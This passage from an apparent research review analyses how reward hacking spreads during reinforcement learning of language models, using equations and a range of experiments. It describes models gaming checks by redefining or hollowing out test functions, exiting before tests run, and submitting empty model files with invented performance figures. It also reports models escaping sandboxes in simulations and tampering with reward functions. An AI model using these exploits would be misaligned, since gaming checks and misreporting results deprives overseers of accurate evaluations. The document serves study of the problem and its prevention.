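*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports evidence that seems to contradict the whole account. The researchers used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a proof that passes is correct. The training set had about 9,600 theorems, and the model wrote 32 attempts at each. For the first 800 theorems, the researchers ranked the attempts by their probability under the starting model, then checked which successful attempts had become more likely by the end of training. Training usually raised the probability of successful proofs that were already probable, but almost never raised the probability of the least probable ones.

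The trained model also solved more theorems than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts, but fewer when each had several hundred. He and colleagues reproduced the bias with a small neural network choosing among 128 actions. They suspect the optimizer rather than GRPO's objective, which in principle encourages rare successes. Their remedy, an "unlikeliness reward", gives less reward to successful proofs that were already probable. Combined with two passes over each batch, it reversed the bias. The model solved 8,065 of the training problems during its single run through them, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO.

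The toy model can reproduce the bias if it includes a third outcome, a genuine solution. Let $h$, $c$ and $f$ be the probabilities of an exploit, a genuine solution and a failure, and give each outcome its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability in the usual way. Under plain gradient ascent on the pass rate, the ratio of exploits to genuine solutions changes at the rate

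$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{c}=f\,(h-c)$$

If exploits are rarer than genuine solutions, the right-hand side is negative and exploits become less likely relative to genuine solutions. When genuine solutions make up more than half of all rollouts, the absolute probability of a very rare exploit also falls. Normalization doesn't reverse this within a single prompt because it changes the length of the expected update but not its direction, as Wang, Li and colleagues showed. GRPO should therefore suppress a rare exploit on problems the model already solves reliably.

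The objection has less force on problems that the model can't solve, because an exploit there has no genuine solutions to compete with and can be the only pass in its group. An exploit may also carry over to other problems, whereas a rare proof mostly helps with its own theorem. The lines that replace a test function are nearly the same for every LeetCode problem, so reinforcing them on one problem makes them more likely on the rest. He and colleagues also tracked the probability of each exact text, whereas an exploit is a whole class of texts. The probability of one text can fall even while the model becomes more likely to use the same idea in other words.

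Wong and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty. They built three LeetCode training sets of 992 problems each, on which the untrained model's success rates were 20, 38 and 49 percent. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking on the easiest set also began about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. Wong and colleagues suggest that the additional correct responses limit reward hacking. An easier set also has fewer problems on which an exploit can be the only passing response, and more groups in which every rollout passes honestly and nothing gets reinforced. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but all of them are consistent with exploits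 growing mainly where genuine solutions are scarce.

### When exploits gain on genuine solutions

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition under which exploits gain on genuine solutions. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so every accepted rollout is either a genuine solution or an exploit. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in continuous time. Their central quantity is the hacked share $q$, the fraction of accepted rollouts that are exploits. Unlike the hack rate, it excludes rejected rollouts.

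Let $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability that the model produces an exploit, a genuine solution and a rejected response. If $p$ is now the total acceptance rate, the log-odds of an exploit among accepted rollouts change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big]$$

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

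Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted rollouts, so the gradient reinforces them more as they become more common. The term is never negative and is close to zero while exploits are rare.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when a change that makes genuine solutions more likely relative to rejected responses also makes exploits more likely relative to genuine solutions. In the LeetCode environment, this could plausibly happen through correct programs that also tamper with the test function.

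Leakage determines whether a rare exploit spreads. In the three-outcome model, where each outcome has its own score, leakage equals −1 and hack bias equals $2q$, so exploits gain only if they already make up more than half of accepted rollouts. In a language model, the same parameters produce all three kinds of response on every prompt, so the scores are not separate. Positive leakage can then raise an exploit from a very low share, and negative leakage can suppress it.

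GRPO's normalization doesn't appear in the formula. On a single prompt, it multiplies the rate of change by a positive number, so it changes the speed but not the sign. Across many prompts, it gives more weight to those with few passes. If few honest solutions compete with exploits on those prompts, this weighting can turn a falling hacked share into a rising one.

Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows. When acceptance rises quickly, exploits and genuine solutions can both replace failures. Correctness falls only when the shift toward exploits outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues show this in small simulated problems where the verifier initially accepts two thirds of responses. With an initial hacked share of 50 percent, correctness fell from the start. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it rose throughout the period they recorded.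 Changing only the features of the rejected responses also changed whether and when correctness declined.

The researchers then ran GRPO on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that ended in the correct pair but was wrong earlier, so copying it was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning then ran for 20 rounds of two prompts with eight rollouts each, using standard-deviation normalization, AdamW, a gradient-norm limit of 1 and no KL penalty.

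| Test results, average of five runs | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Exploits, share of all rollouts | 39.1% | 97.2% |
| Exploits, share of accepted rollouts | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs moved in the same direction after only 320 training rollouts each. The pattern was the same with a second starting mixture that had fewer rejected answers, where acceptance rose from 80.5 to 98.8 percent while correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent.

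The exploit already made up more than half of accepted rollouts in these runs, the point at which even the three-outcome model predicts growth. Large positive advantages played little part. About 70 percent of rollouts passed, so a typical group of eight contained five or six successes, each with an advantage between 0.58 and 0.77. The experiment shows that an already common exploit can displace genuine solutions without the large advantage that a lone success receives. It doesn't test how an exploit grows from a fraction of a percent of rollouts.

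## Hack rates over the course of training

Showing that a rare exploit can become dominant requires measuring its rate throughout training, starting from near zero. Researchers have published few such curves for language models, and one of the clearest comes from the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues.

### A rare exploit takes over a coding run

Before GRPO training, Qwen3-4B cheated by redefining the test function, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its responses in the earlier version of that environment. The researchers trained it for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 256 per step, and repeated the run with three random seeds. They updated only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. Nothing in these runs detected or penalized cheating.

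Exploits became dominant after about 80 to 100 steps. Failed attempts and successful exploits rose together, and eventually the model tampered with the test function in nearly every response, even when it also solved the problem. Wong and colleagues then tested the trained models on 113 held-out problems, with ten responses to each. About 79 percent of the responses were exploits, and another 14 percent were correct answers that also redefined the test function, so the models tampered in about 93 percent of responses.

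The untrained model produced almost no exploits on the same test problems, and neither did a model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. This suggests that neither the wording of the prompt nor practice on LeetCode problems causes the exploits by itself.

Most of the new exploits replaced failed answers. Before training, the model solved about 12 percent of the test problems. Afterward, 14 percent of responses combined a correct answer with tampering, more than the entire earlier solve rate. In some runs, though, these responses became rarer toward the end, and exploits without a correct answer replaced them. Both kinds of response receive the same reward, so the reward did not favor the correct ones.

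With 992 training problems and 16 per step, one pass through the data took 62 steps. If each pass used every problem once, the exploit took over during the second pass, when the model had trained on each problem at most twice. That is too few repetitions for reinforcement on the same problem to explain so much growth, so rewarding the exploit on one problem must have made it more likely on others.

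The early part of such a curve is hard to measure. With 256 rollouts per step, a single hack is 0.39 percent, so a hack rate well below that is measured as zero in most steps. Suppose the rate goes from 0.09 to 50 percent in 90 steps. If it doubles at a steady pace, it reaches about 2 percent at step 45, or five hacks per step. If growth accelerates as in the toy model with a fixed step size, the rate at step 45 is 0.18 percent, or about one hack every two steps. The time of takeover alone can't distinguish these two patterns, but counts pooled over several steps and seeds could.

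Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model had misunderstood what the test function was for. One variation of the prompt explained that the function should raise an error when a test fails, and another explained that defining the function would override the evaluation. They also tried two loopholes in which the prompt showed the test function and the model could alter it. Hacking appeared within 200 steps every time, although exploits reached only about 21 percent with the prompt that explained the errors. Each variation ran once, so the lower figure could be due to the explanation or to ordinary differences between runs.

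### Failed attempts, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang adapted the same environment for two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose models that predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so that any hacking would come from the training in their experiment. No prompt suggested rewriting the test function. The curves had the same three phases with all five random seeds for each model.

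During roughly the first ten steps, a large share of rollouts rewrote the test function. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. In one early response, Llama wrote a program to recover an array from a shuffled list containing each element and its double. It then wrote a test function with three expected answers, which its program didn't match. The response earned 0.5 for compiling and nothing for passing the tests.

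Between about steps 10 and 25, the models largely stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success on medium and hard tasks. From about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time as functions that printed a message such as "All tests passed" and checked nothing. These exploits succeeded, and they dominated the rest of training.

Plotted over training, overall attempts would therefore fall and then rise, while successful exploits would stay low at first and then climb. The general idea of rewriting the tests was common in these models from the start, but the version that worked was much rarer, and training amplified that version.

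The advantage formula may explain why the models moved away from rewriting. In a group with one genuine solution, failed rewrites get negative advantages like any other failure, so a few genuine solutions could have made rewriting less likely through the same calculation that later favored the exploits. Wu and Tang didn't test this explanation.

They suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models what kind of output passes, which made the later exploits more effective. The order of events fits that idea, but a simpler explanation is possible. A test function that checks nothing accepts any solution, so the model can earn full reward much more reliably than it can with real tests. Once the model samples such a function, the exploit can spread without the model understanding the task any better.

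To find out what caused the rebound, Wu and Tang first made the problems easier. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving tasks legitimately and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

Their second test kept the same problems but limited how much the models could learn from solving them. At each step, at most C correct rollouts contributed to the update, with C set to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, the lower the cap, the shorter the decline in hacking and the earlier the rebound. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of easy and hard problems, because the cap changes how much genuine solutions contribute without changing what the model has to solve. It supports the idea that hacking increases when few genuine solutions compete with it. Every run used group-normalized advantages, so the test doesn't separate the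 effect of GRPO's normalization from that of the reward itself.

On test problems where they could rewrite the tests, the trained Phi-4-mini produced exploits in 99.9 percent of responses and Llama in 78.9 percent. Versions trained without write access did so in only 2.5 and 1.9 percent of responses when given it at test time. Training with the loophole also reduced ordinary performance. With the real tests in place, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 percent of the LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2 percent for the version trained without write access. Llama solved 1.9 percent, compared with 6.8 percent. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Phi-4-mini scored 57.3 percent instead of 68.2. This loss of skill is larger than one would expect from Qwen3-4B's LeetCode results.

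### The measured runs side by side

| Run | Algorithm and group size | Loophole | Before or early in training | Takeover | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | GRPO, 16 | Redefine the test function | 0.09% exploits or failed attempts | About steps 80–100 | 79% exploits; another 14% correct but tampering |
| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini | GRPO, size not stated | Rewrite the test function | Frequent attempts, mostly failures | From about step 25 | 99.9% exploits |
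| Wu and Tang, Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO, size not stated | Rewrite the test function | Frequent attempts, mostly failures | From about step 25 | 78.9% exploits |
| Moya and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B | GRPO, 8 | Copy a hint whose last two digits are right | 39.1% exploits | Within 20 rounds | 97.2% exploits |

The final rates were all measured on test problems rather than the last training batch. The first row is the only one where tampering of any kind starts at a fraction of a percent. The takeover times aren't directly comparable, because steps can differ in how many rollouts they contain and how much they change the model, and because not all the times use the 50 percent threshold for onset. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) applies that threshold to 325 coding runs and finds that the starting rate alone doesn't determine onset.

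Exploits also differ in whether a model has to find them by chance during training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments of both kinds. Models that graded themselves found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more. When the reward was a flawed proxy metric, cheating earned rewards from the beginning and became the dominant approach. The Qwen3-4B run resembles only the first case. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the final hack rate alone.

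Hack rates don't always rise sharply during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack using reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, where models learned from examples, the GPT-OSS family generalized hacking much more readily.

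This seems at odds with the takeover in Qwen3-4B, which belongs to the same family. One possible explanation is that a single exploit worked on every LeetCode problem, while EleutherAI's environment had many types of exploit, and rewarding one may do little to reinforce the other 25. The runs in the table also come from environments built to study hacking. Researchers have good reason to choose problems and loopholes on which hacking appears, so the table can't show how often it takes over in ordinary training.

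### What laboratories have disclosed

AI companies have also reported the problem in large training runs. OpenAI described an early case in the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al.), in which a reasoning model training on coding tasks learned to pass without writing a working solution. One exploit ended the program with a success code before the tests ran. Another raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. Like the lines that replace `run_tests()`, both could work on many different problems.

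Outside researchers now routinely use these exploits in their experiments. For example, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in which one of three planted hacks is to exit before the tests can fail. Such experiments are useful because the companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce a run.

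Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. It had picked up the habit from training prompts that mentioned a reviewer and carried it over to tasks that didn't. The model also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

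Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated these behaviors and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again. Returning to the checkpoint undid the reinforcement, whereas fixing only the reward would have left the model to unlearn the habit during the rest of training. This set training back three days, and it worked only because monitoring caught the behavior while a clean checkpoint was still available. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect the tendency to hack until late in training.

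The company's later review gives an idea of how many training tasks had defects. By spring 2026, it was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than its systems could check them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems that included reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations. That figure covers more than hackable tasks, and it doesn't measure the share of rollouts that cheated. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed a monitor's correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

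Anthropic also trained an Opus-class model, without its usual protections, on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that concentrated training on hackable tasks can have serious effects beyond those tasks. It can't show how quickly a rare exploit becomes more common in a normal mix of environments, because Anthropic chose only hackable ones.

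These disclosures describe amplification but do not isolate its cause. Companies seldom publish both the advantage estimator and the hack rate at each step, and the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe either in enough detail to check the calculations for lone successes. Any estimator that reinforces accepted rollouts can strengthen an exploit, so a company would have to repeat a run with only the estimator changed to measure how much group normalization adds, which would be expensive.

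### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it published the algorithm and group size for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also released DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared how often the two models cheated on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Both models had a command line and a Python interpreter. The prompts didn't mention cheating or oversight, and the tasks could be solved honestly.

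DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9 percent, the highest of the 13 models in the study. R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families. One task was to train a machine-learning model and report its performance. R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented performance figures. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

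The gap is large, but the two models differ in much more than the use of GRPO. R1-Zero skipped the fine-tuning on example responses that made up most of DeepSeek-V3's later training. The gap could therefore reflect the absence of training that might have discouraged cheating, as well as rewards that might have encouraged it. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. A cleaner test would train copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, with and without hackable verifiers.

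Each model attempted 40 task instances, ten from each family, and 35 chains of linked tasks. A single exploit among the 40 instances would be 2.5 percent, so the 0.6 percent must come from a larger or finer count. The benchmark also counts some behavior as cheating that this report doesn't define as an exploit, such as reading the grader's hidden files and then submitting a correct answer, even though the task was done. Both figures describe finished models, so they don't show whether R1-Zero's exploits were rare before reinforcement learning or when they became more common.

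### How often the newest models cheat

Finished models have also been through whatever filtering and correction their developers applied, so their cheating rates reflect the whole process. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent.

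InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The seven best-ranked models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. All these developers use reinforcement learning in some form, so it evidently doesn't have to lead to a high rate of cheating.

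The lowest rates are based on few events. Faisal reports five repetitions of each variant, and with 25 scenarios that could mean as few as 125 runs per model, in which case a rate of 0.8 percent would be a single run. The test also counts a broad range of behavior as cheating. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That is harmful and defeats the purpose of the task, but it's quite different from replacing a test function.

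OpenAI attributes part of the recent improvement to training. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the alignment improvements. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company changed other parts of training too, including the pretraining data, so it is unknown how much better grading contributed.

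Results also depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. This is consistent with the LeetCode runs, where exploits did best when genuine solutions were scarce, although the models here had already finished training.

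A low score may also mean that a model recognizes the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating in about 10 percent of Fable 5.2's runs and about 30 percent of Opus 5.5's on a benchmark still in development, while Gray Swan found 4.1 percent for each. In one environment designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate dropped to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment. Still, if a model cheats less when it expects to be tested, its benchmark score will understate how often it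 cheats in ordinary use.

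## How the starting rate and the number of rollouts affect onset

In the growth model with a fixed step size, halving a rare exploit's starting rate about doubles the time it takes to reach half of all rollouts. If real training behaves this way, a lower starting rate delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it, and a short run might end before the exploit takes over. A fair test needs runs that differ in little besides the starting rate, so several groups have planted exploits whose frequency they could choose or at least measure.

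### A rewarded word

The exploit in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is including a single word in the response. The company, which hosts reinforcement-learning runs for customers, trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score, which measured how well the response followed the prompt's instructions, and a hidden score, which was 1 if the response contained the chosen word and 0 if it didn't. No prompt mentioned the hidden score. A program can check for the word without judgment, and every attempt at the exploit succeeds.

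Prime Intellect compared starting rates by asking for a story about an ancient forest, with no further constraints, and rewarding a different word in each of six runs.

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Expected hits per step | Steps to 50% | Calculated: growth model | Calculated: steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | – | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
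| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 47 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 147 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 218 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 431 | 29 |

The last two columns are illustrative calculations, scaled to match the run with "forgotten". The first uses the growth model with mean-centering only and a fixed step size. The second assumes the word's log-odds rise by the same amount at every step.

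Prime Intellect concludes that each doubling of the starting rate brings onset three to five steps earlier above about 1 percent, and that the relationship flattens below that. The table supports the first claim, but it shows the relationship getting steeper at lower rates, not flatter. Each halving of the starting rate delays onset by about 3 steps between 7.81 and 1.56 percent, and by about 25 steps between 1.56 and 0.16 percent. Only "ocean" and "copper", whose onsets are one step apart, look flat.

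The starting rates are too imprecise to determine the shape of the curve. All six match whole numbers of responses out of 640 (535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1). If Prime Intellect measured them on 640 responses, the rate for "Tuesday" is based on a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.004 and 0.9 percent. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest. "Copper" fits easily, as in a copper key or copper-colored leaves. To fit in "Tuesday", the model began writing a different kind of story, and the rates of nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than five percentage points. Some of the delay may come from the difficulty of fitting a word into the story rather than from its rarity.

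The growth-model column assumes mean-centering because that was the trainer's default. Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms*, the trainer's documentation as of May 2026, defines the default advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation. A later version, *Algorithms*, describes the same default. The blog post mentions no change to the default and gives no group size, but a sample configuration from Prime Intellect with the same 128 rollouts per step uses groups of 8. In a group of 8, a lone success would get an advantage of 0.875 times the weight of the hidden score. With standard-deviation normalization, it would get 2.65. If the runs used the default, a rare behavior can take over without the extra amplification from normalization.

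The measured onsets lie between the two calculations. "Midnight" fits a steady pace. The rarer words lag behind that pace, but by much less than the growth model predicts. The lag begins roughly where the expected number of hits per step drops below one. A possible reason is that the trainer, according to later documentation, removes rollouts with zero advantage before the update and averages over the rest. A step with one mixed group can then change the model about as much as a step full of them, so growth stays fairly steady as long as most steps contain a hit. Adam's rescaling of gradients could have a similar effect. Both explanations are guesses, and the first holds only if the trainer already worked this way in May.

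Prime Intellect attributes the delay at low starting rates to an early search phase. If that means waiting for the first example, it explains little of the delay. At a starting rate of 0.16 percent, a story containing "Tuesday" should appear about every five steps, yet the word took more than 100 steps to reach half of all responses. Slow early growth in the word's frequency explains the delay better, unless the true starting rate was far lower than measured.

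The company also concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The rarest word it tested had a starting rate nearly twice that of tampering in the LeetCode runs (0.09 percent), so the experiment provides no evidence about rarer exploits.

Other runs used prompts with explicit writing rules and rewarded the word "silver". The word stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half of all responses over roughly 20 steps. In every run where it took over, the variance of the hidden score within groups peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when between 34 and 58 percent of responses contained the word. The variance of a yes-or-no score is highest when half the responses score yes, so a developer who waited for the peak would get no advance warning.

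Onset also varied when only the visible task changed. "Silver" reached 50 percent after 38 steps when a response had to satisfy every rule at once, which the model almost never managed. It took 47 or 51 steps when the visible score was already perfect, and 58 or 77 when the model could still improve it gradually. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two scores competing for a limited gradient. But with mean-centering, the hidden score adds the same amount to an advantage regardless of how hard the visible task is. Any competition would have to come from another source, such as Adam shrinking the word's share of each step when the visible score also produces large gradients, or the word making the rules harder to follow.

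Telling the model not to write about metals brought the takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely. If so, the earlier takeoff is another effect of the starting rate, but the post doesn't report the rates under each prompt.

### Exploits planted by fine-tuning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied exploits that a model learns from its fine-tuning data. The task gives the model some numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it can cheat by altering either. The researchers check every answer against the original problem without showing the model the result, so their hack rates count only successful exploits.

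Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, only two learned to cheat. Models were then fine-tuned on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2 percent of them (fewer than 200) by cheating. The fine-tuned models still had hack rates near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several started exploiting the test within 100 steps. The hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

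The researchers repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing the cheating answers from the fine-tuning data, and the hack rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement-learning run. Whether the exploit took over within that run therefore depended on fewer than 200 examples, even though the hack rate before training looked negligible.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of exploits in the fine-tuning set of 2,000 answers, using 5, 10 or 20 percent. In all three small models they tested, hacking rose most slowly with 5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent with every mixture, so the share of exploits affected only how quickly it got there. In the two Qwen models, the 5 percent mixture also led to lower final rates of about 19 and 40 percent, compared with 45 to 52 percent for the other mixtures.

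The planted examples also affected which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning, changed the target to a number it could reach and never rewrote the test.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give a more exact relationship between rate and onset in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They used a second language model as a judge, which compares each answer with a reference solution and sometimes accepts an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". An exploit earns reward only if the model being trained produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the rates of these two events by the number of rollouts per step. The result is the exploit's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in a step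 at the start of training.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at controlled rates, then ran GRPO for 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step in groups of eight, using standard-deviation normalization. They define onset as the first of two consecutive tests in which an exploit's share of responses is at least five percentage points above its starting level. This comes much earlier than the 50 percent threshold.

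Twelve of the 33 main runs with planted exploits reached this onset. In all twelve, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. Ranking the exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted which took hold first in six runs, and ranking them by the model's own rate alone would have done so in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset (a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales), which is close to the inverse relationship in the growth model. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

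That figure isn't a general safety threshold. If the inverse relationship continues below it, those exploits would have taken hold in longer runs. In the first LeetCode runs, which used a different model and loophole and a learning rate 70 times as high, an exploit with an exposure of at most 0.23 took over within about 100 steps. But for a given training recipe, low exposure delays takeover. One run without planted exploits produced only 5 matching responses out of 76,800, and no exploit took hold.

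Exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to take hold on easy problems, which the untrained model had solved in five to seven of eight attempts. Every onset occurred on problems it had solved only once or twice, where a rewarded exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage as on the easy ones. Exposure predicted only the first exploit to take hold. In several runs a second exploit later replaced it, and Lyu and colleagues found that the judge accepted the replacement more often than the original.

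### When a higher starting rate comes with a later onset

The 325 LeetCode runs by Deng and colleagues appear to contradict this pattern. In some comparisons, a model that cheated more often before training took considerably longer to reach onset. The runs cover 33 training recipes, two model sizes (Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B) and two loopholes: rewriting the test function and hardcoding the examples shown in the prompt.

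The way Deng and colleagues count hacks may explain part of this. For the test-rewriting loophole, their hack rate includes failed attempts with a defective test function as well as correct answers with a weakened test. A model can therefore start with a high hack rate made up mostly of failures that earn no reward. Its exposure in Lyu and colleagues' sense would be low, and training might even suppress the failed attempts, as it may have done in Wu and Tang's runs. Similarly, with the hardcoding loophole, wrong solutions that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at first and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues don't report onset against the rate of rewarded exploits alone, so this explanation is untested.

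The training recipe also affects onset when the starting model is the same. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, below Deng and colleagues' default of 7 × 10⁻⁵, most runs apparently ended before exploits reached half of all rollouts. The paper doesn't state this directly, but it records the last step as the onset for such runs, and both real and simulated predictions of this recipe's median onset have an error of exactly zero.

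The order of the training problems had a large effect on onset. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems, where genuine solutions are scarce, are then concentrated later in training. Four orders they designed with the help of a simulator delayed onset in real training by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary orders, one of them random. A developer could therefore nearly double the time to onset without changing the model's starting rate.

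Repeated runs of one recipe differ a lot too. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with Qwen3-4B and repeatedly split the ten runs into two sets of five. The median onsets of the two sets differed by 23.5 percent on average, and by 44.5 percent for the recipe that put the most hack-prone problems last. Single runs should vary even more than these medians. Prime Intellect reported only one run for each word, so small differences between words are weak evidence of a real effect.

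The simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else for each training problem. At each simulated step, it draws a group of outcomes for each selected problem, computes their advantages with standard-deviation normalization, and adjusts the probabilities for that problem and for others. Deng and colleagues fitted these adjustments to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted onset for eight recipes with the larger model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the recipes were predicted in exactly the right order. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67.

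Without the recipe that had zero error, the simulator's average error rises to 12.9 percent, still about half that of the real runs. But this accuracy depends on detailed starting rates. For the test-rewriting loophole, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about as many rollouts as 4,000 ordinary training steps would produce. They need to do this only once per starting model, but few developers would measure a rare exploit that thoroughly. The simulator's success suggests that starting rates are informative when measured for each problem and combined with the rest of the recipe, but that a single average leaves out too much.

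### Discovery and advantage in larger groups

Deng and colleagues also compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt and found that onset can come earlier with more rollouts. They attribute this to the model having more chances to discover a rare exploit. But a larger group also gives a lone success a larger advantage.

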